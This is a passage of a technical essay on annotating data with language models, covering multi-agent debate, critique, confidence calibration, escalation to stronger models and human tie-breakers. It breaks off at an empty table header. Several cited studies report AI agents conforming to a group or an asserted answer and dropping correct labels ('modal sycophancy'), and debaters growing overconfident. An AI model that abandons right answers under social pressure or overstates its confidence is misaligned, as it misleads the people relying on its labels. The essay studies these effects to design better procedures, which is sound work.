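Debate can lose right answers even when it makes the group more accurate. In one group of Qwen3-4B agents, the accuracy of the vote on 300 exam questions rose from 72.3% to 76.3% over five rounds. Over the same rounds, the share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer fell from 84.0% to 76.3%. By the end, when the vote was wrong, no agent still had the right answer for a later judge or human to find. An annotation project should therefore keep the original labels and rationales.

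### Agreement without accuracy

An experiment needs a control to show whether agents learn from each other or merely benefit from a second attempt. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) used two controls in an experiment with teams of ten identical agents, which worked for three rounds on hard mathematics problems (GSM-Hard) and hard exam questions (MMLU-Hard). In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' rationales. In one control, each agent revised its own answer alone. In the other, each agent read rationales about unrelated problems. The final answer was chosen by vote in every condition. The table also shows agreement, the average share of agents giving the team's most common answer.

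| Test and model | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: unrelated rationales | Accuracy: alone | Agreement: debate | Agreement: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
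| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |

Debate was less accurate than revising alone in every row, although the differences for Llama were small enough to be due to chance. For Qwen and Llama, debate also produced much more agreement, so a team that judged the method by agreement would have chosen the less accurate procedure. Unrelated rationales did better than relevant ones in five of the six rows. Bertalanič and Fortuna note that some of the unrelated rationales may have contained useful methods, so the result doesn't prove that relevant rationales did harm. But it gives no evidence that they helped more than unrelated ones.

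Ministral abandoned 70.0% of its right answers on the mathematics problems, compared with 14.8% on the exam questions, but some of the losses in mathematics may have been formatting failures. Bertalanič and Fortuna capped replies at 350 tokens on the mathematics test. They had raised the cap on the exam questions because the 350-token limit caused many badly formatted answers, especially from Ministral.

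The agents often moved to the group's most common answer from the previous round. The rate ranged from 26.5% to 85.5% across the six rows and was highest for Qwen on the exam questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this "modal sycophancy", but the measure also counts agents that moved to a right answer for good reasons. On the mathematics problems, Qwen corrected 18.8% of its wrong answers and changed only 6.9% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its individual agents probably improved during the debate. Their final vote was still worse than that of agents working alone, which would make sense if the debate made their remaining errors more alike.

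Debate also used roughly two to three and a half times as many tokens as agents revising alone. For Qwen on the mathematics problems, it took 18,240 tokens per problem, against 5,396 for ten agents revising alone. Most of the extra tokens came from reading other agents' rationales. Two annotators discussing only contested items would use far fewer, so for adjudication the accuracy results matter more than token use.

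Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied debates between pairs of agents, which are closer to the case of two annotators. They had Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B debate for five rounds, both in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. On questions where the agents initially disagreed and one was right, between 55% and 86% of debates, depending on the pair and the test, ended without both agents giving the right answer. Some of these debates ended with the agents still disagreeing, so a smaller percentage ended with both agreeing on a wrong answer.

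For these models, asking a judge to choose between the answers worked better than waiting for the debaters to agree. When Qwen3-32B read a two-agent debate and chose, it was wrong on 36–46% of such disagreements. On everyday-knowledge questions, the mixed pair scored 81.0% by discussion alone and 86.5% with the judge, while the better model by itself scored 85.5%. On the harder MMLU Pro exam questions, the figures were 65.8%, 72.3% and 66.5%.

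Yao and colleagues blame conformity between the models. They had GPT-5-mini rate how far each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning independently, and found a correlation of 0.902 between this rating and how often an agent abandoned a right answer. Part of that correlation is probably an artifact of the rating prompt, which told GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others.

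Telling agents to be more or less agreeable changed the results only modestly. Across 81 combinations of personality prompts, the mixed pair's accuracy on the everyday-knowledge questions ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%, and was highest when both agents were told to think independently. Even then, the pair was less accurate than the better model alone.

### A panel of newer models

These experiments mostly used models that are now old or small. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a newer model on a task much closer to annotation, deciding whether a text supports a claim. Three GPT-5.5 Chat agents read the same claim and evidence. Ji prompted one to look for unsupported details, one to defend reasonable inferences and one to check that the evidence covered every part of the claim. They judged the claim independently, read each other's arguments and judged it again. A fixed rule then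 combined their final verdicts, mostly by majority.

Ji compared the panel with a single GPT-5 mini on six datasets:

| Dataset | GPT-5 mini alone | GPT-5.5 Chat panel | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (small changes to facts) | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 |
| Composed (four claims joined together) | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved texts) | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 |
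| HaluEval (invented answers) | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 |

None of these differences measures the effect of discussion, because the panel and the single-model reference used different models. GPT-5.5 Chat might have gained 8.5 points on VitaminC without any debate. When Ji used a reasoning model as the reference instead, the difference on VitaminC changed to −1.3 points. The gain on Composed is statistically reliable but of little practical value. Both systems labelled almost everything unsupported, and half of the items are unsupported, so the panel's 50.5% is barely better than always giving that label.

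Where the panel's label differed from GPT-5 mini's, the new label was correct 54.3% of the time on RAGTruth, 50.2% on Composed and 29.6% on WiCE. Changed labels were therefore slightly more accurate than the originals on RAGTruth, about as accurate on Composed and much less accurate on WiCE. These shares are hard to interpret because Ji counts 3,792 changes on RAGTruth, although 500 items in six speaking orders give only 3,000 panel verdicts. The count may treat the three agents separately.

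Ji also measured how much the second round added by comparing the meaning of each new argument with what the agents had already written. On a scale where 0 means no new content, the median was 0.068. The typical second-round argument was closer to another agent's first-round argument (0.088) than to its own author's (0.145), perhaps partly because there were two other agents' arguments for it to resemble. The agents seem to have mostly restated arguments and borrowed from each other.

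The panel still changed the threshold for calling a claim supported. On VitaminC, it recognised 76.4% of supported claims, compared with GPT-5 mini's 58.4%, with almost no change on unsupported ones. On RAGTruth, it was stricter, catching 10.7 percentage points more of the unsupported claims but accepting 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones. A shift like this raises accuracy if it corrects an annotator that was too strict or too lenient, and it can do so even if the panel understands individual items no better than the annotator did.

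One of Ji's smaller tests gives better evidence for discussion, because it compares the same panel under two conditions. On WiCE, accuracy was 83.6% when the agents could see the full history of the earlier round and 78.8% when they couldn't. Even a round with few new arguments may therefore help agents notice a detail they had missed. But discussion can't supply evidence that none of the agents has. Their shared errors also persisted in a later test of different role prompts, where 49 of 120 items stayed wrong under every version.

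### When the dispute is more useful than the verdict

*How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* tested discussion as an annotation method. Two GPT-4o mini coders worked on learning dialogues, human rights cases, interviews and medical abstracts, with five labels from each collection. They considered one label at a time and marked it present, absent or undecidable. When they disagreed, they discussed the item for up to three rounds, then wrote a rule for similar cases if they had reached agreement or recorded the disagreement if they hadn't. Both then recoded the whole dataset with the discussions and new rules in the prompt.

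Kappa between the two coders was above 0.85 on every label, but their F1 scores against the reference labels averaged only 0.68 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. Accuracy averaged 0.60 on items where the coders conflicted or at least one answered "undecidable". This figure shows how unreliable labels on the difficult items were, but it doesn't measure how often discussion picks the right label, because it includes items that weren't ordinary disagreements.

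Later coding was more accurate where discussions had run longer, where fewer had ended in agreement, and where the coders had correctly resolved fewer conflicts. The paper suggests that long disputes over borderline cases bring out details that clarify what a label covers. If so, a discussion can improve the codebook even when it doesn't settle the item that started it.

These are statistical associations, and the effects are small. Nobody controlled which disputes were resolved, so differences between the items could explain part of the pattern. The rules also came from the same model that made the mistakes, and in the tutoring project described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to improve a codebook without the experts' judgments. It seems sensible to have a person check any rule that two annotators write before applying it to thousands of items. The finding is also a good reason not to press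 annotators for a consensus, since a dispute they can't resolve may show where the codebook needs work.

### Two reasoning models on checkable questions

The best results for discussion come from Vamosi and Forkert (2026), in *CRAwDAD*. They paired Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A randomly chosen model answered first, and the other examined its reasoning. The discussion stopped if they agreed. Otherwise, the first model could defend or revise its answer, and the second could then respond once more. The last answer stood even if they still disagreed.

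Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.16% to 89.41%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.03% to 87.45%. Both models ended above the 84.16% that a project would have got by always keeping Qwen3's original answer. The gains were largest on the hardest questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. On these, Qwen3 went from 71.53% to 80.35% and DeepSeek-R1 from 67.94% to 80.04%. When the models disagreed, discussion changed wrong answers to right ones far more often than the reverse.

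One example shows why the exchange worked. Talent and hard work both help people get into elite institutions, and among those admitted the two have a correlation of −0.66. The question is whether talent affects how hard people work. DeepSeek-R1 took the strong correlation as evidence that it does. Qwen3 pointed out that selection alone could produce the correlation, because less talented people need to work harder to get in. DeepSeek-R1 then changed its answer to "no", which is correct. Qwen3 had identified a specific mistake, and DeepSeek-R1 could check the objection against the causal relationships stated in the question.

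Yao and colleagues also used Qwen3-32B in their much less successful debates, but with its extended reasoning switched off, which may explain some of the difference. The questions in *CRAwDAD* were also more formal, and each had an answer that followed from explicit rules. A dispute over "What next?" is similar when it depends on whether the tutor had already split up the problem, which the annotators can check in the transcript, but less so when they have to guess what the tutor wanted the student to reveal.

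*CRAwDAD* has no control in which each model revises alone, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempt. Vamosi and Forkert tested only one pair of models, and running it on the full set took 380 hours. The two models are related, since the DeepSeek model started from Qwen2.5. The second model also saw the first one's answer before giving its own, so some of their immediate agreements may have been deference. An annotation project can avoid this by collecting both labels independently before any discussion.

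An annotator with the right label can lose a discussion because it never states its reasons. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 100 characters or fewer in 22.6% of its debate turns, sometimes just "yes" or "no", although its hidden reasoning was about as long as Qwen3's. It was also less persuasive, which Vamosi and Forkert attribute partly to these short replies. A project should therefore require every reply to cite the text and the codebook rule it relies on.

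Starting a discussion only when models disagree also worked better than relying on one model's confidence. Yoa and colleagues start a debate only when the lead model's word probabilities suggest that it is unsure, which reduces calls to other models. But Vamosi and Forkert calculate that accuracy would have been 5.7% lower if they had relied on the first model's stated confidence and skipped the second model's answer. Comparing the two answers revealed mistakes that the first model was confident about. After at most four turns, only 148 of the 10,112 questions remained in dispute, few enough for a person to review.

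## Reading confidence and agreement after a revision

A team usually has no reference labels for most of its items, but it can still measure the annotators' agreement and stated confidence after a critique, a rebuttal or a discussion. Both can rise substantially while accuracy barely changes.

### More agreement, similar accuracy

In the running example, two annotators label 10,000 items. Each is right on 85% of them, and they disagree on 1,400, of which each is right on 700. Suppose the team returns each contested item to the first annotator and says "The answer should be X", where X is the second annotator's label. In tests by Kim and Khashabi, this bare assertion had an average break rate of 75.7% and a repair rate of 92.9%.

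At those rates, the first annotator corrects 650 wrong labels but changes 530 right ones to wrong. It adopts 1,180 of the second annotator's labels in total, so agreement rises from 86% to about 98%. If the two labels are equally common, kappa rises from 0.72 to 0.96. But the first annotator gains only 120 right labels overall, so its accuracy rises from 85% to just 86.2%.

Side-by-side judging has a break rate of 31.1% and a repair rate of 55.7%, and it produces less agreement but better labels. The table treats the judge's choice as the first annotator's new label. It also includes the extreme case in which the first annotator copies every rival label.

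| Procedure on contested items | Agreement | First annotator's accuracy | Accuracy of agreed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 85.0% | 90.7% |
| Side-by-side judging | 92.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| "The answer should be X" | 97.8% | 86.2% | 86.4% |
| Copying the rival label | 100% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

More generally, if the contested items are a share *c* of the total and the annotator starts out right on half of them, then with break rate *b* and repair rate *r*

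rise in agreement = *c* × (*r* + *b*) / 2

rise in accuracy = *c* × (*r* − *b*) / 2

The bare assertion has a very large sum and a small difference. The table's last column also matters because many projects trust the labels their annotators agree on, and those labels become less accurate as the procedure adds wrong agreements.

These rates come from multiple-choice questions, so the percentages are only illustrative. The formulas work for any rates, but they assume that only one annotator revises. If the team challenged both annotators at once and each revised independently at these rates, the two would swap labels on about 70% of the contested items and still disagree.

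Even before any revision, models can agree with each other more than with people, as they did on the Brazilian legal documents. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same pattern on all seven of its datasets with graded ratings. It compared three language models with JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each allowed label and writes no text. For essays by language learners, weighted kappa averaged 0.38 among the models and 0.18 between models and people. The models were also much stricter. People put 36.3% of the ratings in the top two levels, while no model put more than 4.2% there. Part of that gap depends on how the researchers rounded the human averages, since nearly half fell exactly between two levels.

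### Why both sides can't expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found misplaced confidence without using reference labels. They had ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, argue assigned sides of six policy questions in debates with an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. When models debated copies of themselves and knew that the opponent was equally capable, the average rating rose from 64.1% after the opening to 75.2% at the end.

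Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100%, and they can't both be right to expect more than 50%. In a single debate, if their figures add up to more than 100%, part of the excess could come from the two sides having different information, because each gave its figure before seeing the opponent's latest speech. But every debate has one winner and one loser, so accurate figures would average 50% over many debates, even if one side of a question were easier to argue. An average of 75.2% is therefore about 25 points too high, whoever won.

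Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% helped, but their average confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. In debates between different models, average confidence rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, and in 61.7% of those debates both sides ended at 75% or higher. Prompting the models to also consider why their opponent might win limited the rise to about three points.

The experiment suggests that a model can become more confident by arguing for a position, even when the opposing case is just as good. But these models are old, and the experiment doesn't measure confidence in labels. The debaters also defend assigned sides, whereas an annotator defends its own label.

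Self-critique can raise or lower a model's confidence. In *CritiCal* (2025), a Llama model became less confident over several rounds of self-critique, while a Qwen model became more confident. A change in confidence may therefore reflect the model's general tendency more than the quality of the label.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is one of two separate ways a confidence figure can be good. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the share of labels that are right, so about 80% of the labels with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups labels by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

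Confidence can also rank right labels above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means confidence ranks them no better than chance, and 1 means every right label has higher confidence than every wrong one.

An annotator that is right on 85% of items and always gives 85% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence scores can't help a team choose which labels to review. Another annotator that gives 99% confidence to every right label and 95% to every wrong one ranks them perfectly, despite its high confidence in the wrong ones. A team needs good ranking to choose items for review and good calibration to estimate how many errors remain. A critique that adds the same few points to every confidence score changes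 the calibration but not the ranking.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest measure of confidence is a number that the annotator states with its label, such as "Scaffolding, 90%". Models tend to state numbers that are too high. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to correct this by warning models that they had been overconfident in past evaluations. On tests of whether texts were faithful to their sources, the warning cut calibration error by 3.6 points on average for five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Asking a model to argue for both answers before deciding barely changed the error. Even with both additions, calibration error was 9.1% for GPT-5.4 and 11.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A warning may simply lower all the figures, which can improve calibration without improving the ranking of labels by confidence.

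Token probabilities are a second source of confidence scores. Before a model writes its label, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a program can compare the probabilities for "Scaffolding" and "Prompting". Researchers used to prefer this method, but Hsiao found that it no longer had a clear advantage. Across GPT models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, scores based on stated confidence came steadily closer to experts' ratings of summaries, while scores based on token probabilities fluctuated.

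Token probabilities are unavailable or restricted for many current models. Anthropic has never made them available for Claude, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. Also, if the annotator writes its rationale before the label, the rationale may make one label almost certain, so a high probability doesn't show that a second attempt would reach the same conclusion.

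Repeated sampling tests that directly by measuring confidence as the share of runs that give the same label. Changing something irrelevant between runs helps, as it does when sorting disagreements, because an annotator can repeat the same mistake every time. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two responses, then choose again with the order reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had given at least 90% confidence in 52% of the cases where it changed its verdict. Averaging its stated probabilities over the two orders raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.905. JEV rarely changed a confident verdict, and averaging didn't improve its ranking.

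Any of these figures can come from before or after a critique. The earlier one is usually the safer guide to which items need review, because the annotator hasn't yet read an argument for changing or keeping its label. The later one may be better if the critique included a concrete check. A team can test which is better by comparing their AUROCs on labelled items. Labels that go from 90% confidence in Scaffolding to 90% confidence in Prompting without a new fact or rule are worth checking closely, because one of the two figures was badly wrong.

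### Accepting confident labels and escalating the rest

If confidence ranks labels well, a team can accept a cheap model's confident labels and pay for a stronger model only on the others. Li and colleagues tested this with JEV and GPT-6 Astra. JEV's verdict stood if its confidence, measured as its highest label probability, reached a set threshold. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra gave the final verdict without seeing JEV's.

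The main tests used 1,500 pairs of responses from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 350 harder pairs from JudgeBench, which covers expert knowledge, logic, mathematics and code. A third set, from HaluEval, had 3,000 answers to check against supplied evidence. JEV alone matched GPT-6 Astra on RewardBench, at 92.5%, and was 1.1 points behind on HaluEval. On JudgeBench, it scored 78.6%, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6 Astra. JEV did well when the verdict was clear from the text, but badly when it had to work something out. A thousand judgments cost about 4 cents with JEV and about $12 with GPT-6 Astra.

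The researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 pairs and tested it on 1,610 others. They later ran the procedure live on two new sets of problems where JEV was weak, choosing a stricter threshold for each from 100 labelled pairs.

| Test pairs | JEV alone | Combined | GPT-6 Astra alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
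| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Both (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| New sets, live (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

The combination beat GPT-6 Astra on RewardBench because the two models made different mistakes, and 82% of JEV's mistakes were among the escalated pairs. On the new sets, the combination kept GPT-6 Astra's accuracy only by escalating most of the pairs, so it saved much less. Thresholds also don't transfer safely. When the stronger model was GPT-5.6 Sol, the same selection method gave a threshold of 0.7, and the combination scored 4.8 points below GPT-5.6 Sol alone on JudgeBench.

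Routing by confidence fails when the first model is wrong but highly confident. JEV's AUROC was 0.84 on pairs written in the same style, but 0.76 when the worse response was the more elaborate one. On general responses with no reference text, its AUROC was 0.50, and it was right only 53.5% of the time despite an average confidence of 91%.

Confidence can also be used to decide when to ask for a self-critique. In *CAMEL* (2026), a judge gives a quick verdict and reflects at length only if its confidence is low. On RewardBench, reflection corrected 77 more verdicts than it made wrong. On RM-Bench, where the quick verdicts were less accurate, the difference was 1,233. Training had made this judge less confident overall, so lower confidence isn't necessarily a bad sign.

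### Confident errors that models share

Rao and Callison-Burch were less optimistic about how much escalation improves accuracy. They took JEV's twelve most confident errors on each of their seven graded datasets and checked what GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had answered. The three models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from independent errors. Combining JEV with one of them beat the best single model by at most 2.7 points, even with a threshold chosen using the test answers. Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguity in the items. Among items rated by several people, most of JEV's confident errors were on ones that divided the raters.

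Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a stronger second model. JEV gave one label a probability of 1 on 2,332 items and was right on 97.8% of them. JEV and GPT-6 Astra were either both right or both wrong on all but two of these items, so they shared about 50 apparent errors that neither disagreement nor low confidence would have revealed.

But some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the benchmarks. From a subset of 990 items, the team reviewed all 163 on which JEV or GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the benchmark label, along with 20 on which both matched it. One team member judged these items without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. Claude Fable 5.1 then judged the same items, and one of the paper's authors settled the 39 on which the two differed.

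On HaluEval, both models' answers differed from the benchmark's label on 26 of the reviewed items, and the reviewers found the label wrong on 24 of them. Correcting the labels raised JEV's accuracy on the 240 HaluEval answers in the subset from 87.5% to 95.8%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 86.7% to 98.3%, which put GPT-6 Astra ahead. On JudgeBench, the reviewers mostly confirmed the original result, siding with GPT-6 Astra on 57 of 69 disputes and with JEV on one. The corrected accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because the team barely checked items where both models matched the benchmark, and some of those labels may also be wrong. When two models agree with each other but not with a reference label, a person should read the item before anyone decides whether the models or the label is wrong.

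With two annotators, it makes sense to escalate an item if they disagree or if either is unsure. Disagreement can reveal mistakes that one model makes confidently, as Vamosi and Forkert found with questions about cause and effect. Low confidence may reveal some of the 800 errors that the annotators share in the running example.

### What to log

A project can avoid most of these misreadings if it stores the following for every item:

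- each annotator's first label, rationale and confidence, saved before it sees any other annotator's output
- the model version, the prompt and the version of the codebook
- what each revision step showed the annotator, including the order of the labels
- the label and confidence after every step
- the final label, and the person, model or rule that chose it

A project with reference labels should report the accuracy of the first labels separately, because the gain from revision can be misleading. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about video, points out that the gain shrinks as first answers improve. At the repair rate of 30% and break rate of 10% used earlier, an annotator that starts at 50% accuracy gains ten points to reach 60%. One that starts at 70% gains only two points to reach 72%, so choosing the annotator with the larger gain would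 mean choosing the less accurate labels.

Kappa should also come from the first labels, since later agreement partly measures how readily one annotator copies the other.

Overwriting the first labels does the most damage if a person reviews the disagreements later. After the bare assertion, only 220 of the 1,400 contested items are still contested. A reviewer who settled all 220 correctly would bring accuracy to 86.7%. If the first labels had been kept, the same reviewer could review all 1,400 items and reach 92%, because these include the 530 on which the first annotator abandoned a correct label.

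## Giving the tie-break to a human

The 92% accuracy in the running example holds only if the reviewer is always right. Real reviewers make mistakes, probably most of them on contested items. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, the specialists agreed with each other only 60% of the time on the texts the models disagreed about most.

### What 60% agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose two experts each have the same chance *p* of being right on a contested item with two possible labels, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

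*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.6

This gives *p* ≈ 0.72 or 0.28. If experts are right more often than not, each is right on about 72% of contested items, and a single expert brings overall accuracy to 78% + 14% × 0.724, or about 88.1%. (The same 60% gave 86.4% earlier because that calculation scored one expert against another's labels, which are sometimes wrong themselves.)

A majority of three such experts is right on *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or about 81%, of contested items, which raises overall accuracy to about 89.4%. The third expert judges only the 40% of those items on which the first two differ, so the total is 2,800 + 560 = 3,360 judgments.

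Most of the benefit comes from the first expert. Compared with keeping one annotator's labels, the first 1,400 judgments add about 313 right labels, or one for every 4.5 judgments. The next 1,960 add about 125, or one for every 16. But a second expert also shows which labels to trust. Labels that two experts agree on are right 87% of the time, compared with only 72% for those the third expert decides, so recording which items needed the third expert is useful.

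The 72% depends heavily on the experts' errors being independent. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the same 60% agreement implies that each expert is right on 67% of the items. At 0.2, it implies 50%, no better than chance. Experts who trained together, or who misread the same wording, could easily make errors that correlated. But experts would probably agree more often on ordinary disagreements than on these unusually divisive texts.

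The 88.1% figure is hardly comparable with the 86.7% from side-by-side judging by models. Kim and Khashabi measured their models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The expert figure is inferred from agreement on political texts that had no answer key. Experts might score far above 72% on questions with definite answers, and the models might do much worse on the political texts.

### Ways to organise the review

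The cheapest arrangement is one blind tie-breaker, who makes 1,400 judgments in the running example. A blind tie-breaker may see both competing labels without knowing which annotator gave which, as the reviewers of the tutoring labels and the peer-review claims did, or may see no labels or verdicts at all, like the reviewer in the study by Li and colleagues. Showing the labels makes the task quicker, but hiding them gives a more independent judgment.

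Some disputes stay open even after a careful review. When Li and colleagues reviewed the JudgeBench disputes about reasoning, coding and mathematics, they sided with GPT-6 Astra in all 43 cases they could decide. On RewardBench, which includes many comparisons of chat responses, they sided with GPT-6 Astra on 17 of 29 disputes and with JEV on five, and reached no decision on seven. A reviewer who breaks ties should therefore be able to answer "can't tell". Otherwise they have to guess, and the data won't show which decisions were guesses.

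A more reliable method is to have two people judge each item separately and bring in a third if they disagree. As with a third model, the extra vote guarantees a majority only for yes-or-no labels.

The two reviewers can discuss their differences until they agree, instead of calling in a third person. The risk, as with models, is that one simply defers to the other.

A senior panel is the most expensive option and makes sense only for a few important cases. Its members may know more than the ordinary reviewers, but they can still be wrong, and usually nobody is left to check their decisions.

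### Summaries that two models and a benchmark disputed

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) combined separate review with discussion and voting. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries for hallucinations, information that the source article doesn't support. The summaries came from two benchmarks, QAGS-C and SummEval, whose existing labels were based on three experts' judgments. Each model gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words it found.

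Two of the researchers reviewed summaries where the two models' labels and the existing label didn't all match. They covered all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. They first labeled the summaries separately, agreeing on 87.8% in QAGS-C and 83% in SummEval, then discussed the rest. When they still disagreed, they took a majority vote over five labels: the existing one, the two models' and their own two.

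That last step is a poor tie-breaker. With only two possible labels, the reviewers' votes cancel out, so the decision goes back to the three labels that were in dispute. If both models had disagreed with the existing label, their label would win automatically. A third reviewer would have added some new evidence.

When both models disagreed with the existing label, the final label matched theirs on 15 of 21 summaries in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. Across both benchmarks, when only Gemini differed from the other two labels, the final label matched Gemini's in 26 of 35 cases. When only GPT-5 Mini differed, the final label matched its label in only four of 22. The revised labels raised Gemini's measured accuracy on QAGS-C from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

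Many of the original labels were probably wrong. But the reviewers applied their own definitions of hallucination, so part of the change may come from a stricter standard. As in the tutoring project, any mistake that the models and the existing labels shared stayed in the reference.

### Senior doctors and the hardest diagnoses

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) used panels at two levels. For each of 300 patients at a large public hospital in South Africa, two specialists studied the records separately and then agreed on a diagnosis. Ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, diagnosed the same patients. The team then gave its two most senior panels the 20 cases on which the models and specialists disagreed most. These panels saw both sides' diagnoses before giving their own.

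Three models scored every diagnosis from 1 to 5 by how well it matched the senior panels' diagnosis. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.29 and the original specialists averaged 2.57. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the specialists, but the difference exceeded 95% confidence only for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

This result is striking but narrow. Cases chosen for extreme disagreement with the models will include unusually many specialists' mistakes, so the scores don't show how specialists and models compare on ordinary patients. The senior panels had also read the models' diagnoses, which may have influenced them. The three scoring models were also among the ten being tested, though the team found no sign that they favoured their own diagnoses.

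While reviewing the 20 cases, the team also discovered a fault that no vote could have found. The models had received every radiology report as an image of 128 by 128 pixels, far too small for a person to read. With readable reports, the average score rose for six of the seven models compared, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's went from 2.90 to 3.28. Some of the original disagreement had probably come from missing context. A human tie-breaker may notice this sort of problem, but only if they can open the files an annotator received as well as see the competing labels.

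### Seeing the model's label first

Anchoring is the influence of early information on a later judgment. A reviewer who first reads a sensible argument that "What next?" is Scaffolding may look for the steps in the transcript and never seriously consider Prompting. The reviewer's label then adds less independent evidence than it appears to.

The hallucination study shows a pattern that anchoring could produce. At least one model had quoted an unsupported passage in 101 of the 141 disputed summaries, and the final label was "hallucinated" for 94 of them. In the other 40, the existing label was "hallucinated" but neither model had quoted anything, and the final label stayed "hallucinated" for only 13. One would expect these results if the models were usually right, but also if a quoted passage steers the person reading it. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons may have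 influenced the reviewers, and they had no comparison group of reviewers who worked without seeing those reasons.

The usual way to reduce anchoring is to reveal the model's label only after the reviewer has chosen one. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) followed this order in *WhoSaidIt*, a study at the language-learning company Duolingo. Their annotators labelled short texts in eleven languages for what the texts suggest about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. The team then compared these labels with a model's and sent some of the disagreements to a senior expert, who kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The team chose this order to reduce anchoring but didn't test how much difference it made.

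A project could apply the same idea to contested items like this:

1. The reviewer sees the item, its context and the codebook, and records a label and a reason.
2. The reviewer then sees both models' labels and reasons, in random order and without the models' names.
3. The reviewer may change the label, but has to cite the fact or rule that justifies the change.
4. The project saves both labels, so that it can count repairs and breaks.

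People can still give up a right answer after recording it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, then let them question a GPT-4o adviser assigned to argue one side. When the adviser argued against a wrong answer, people switched to the right one in 74.7% of sessions, but they also abandoned a right answer in 50.7% of the sessions where the adviser argued against it.

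### Letting two models argue before a human judge

In a debate, the judge hears the case for both answers. The method comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent can attack it.

Rahman and colleagues compared debate with the single adviser, which they call consultancy. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical views, and ran 448 sessions of each kind. In the debates, two GPT-4o debaters argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either.

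Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules. 92 people each read a debate, and 80 others each dealt with a single adviser.

Both studies recorded people's answers before and after, so their percentages can be turned into counts of changes in each direction:

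| Study and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
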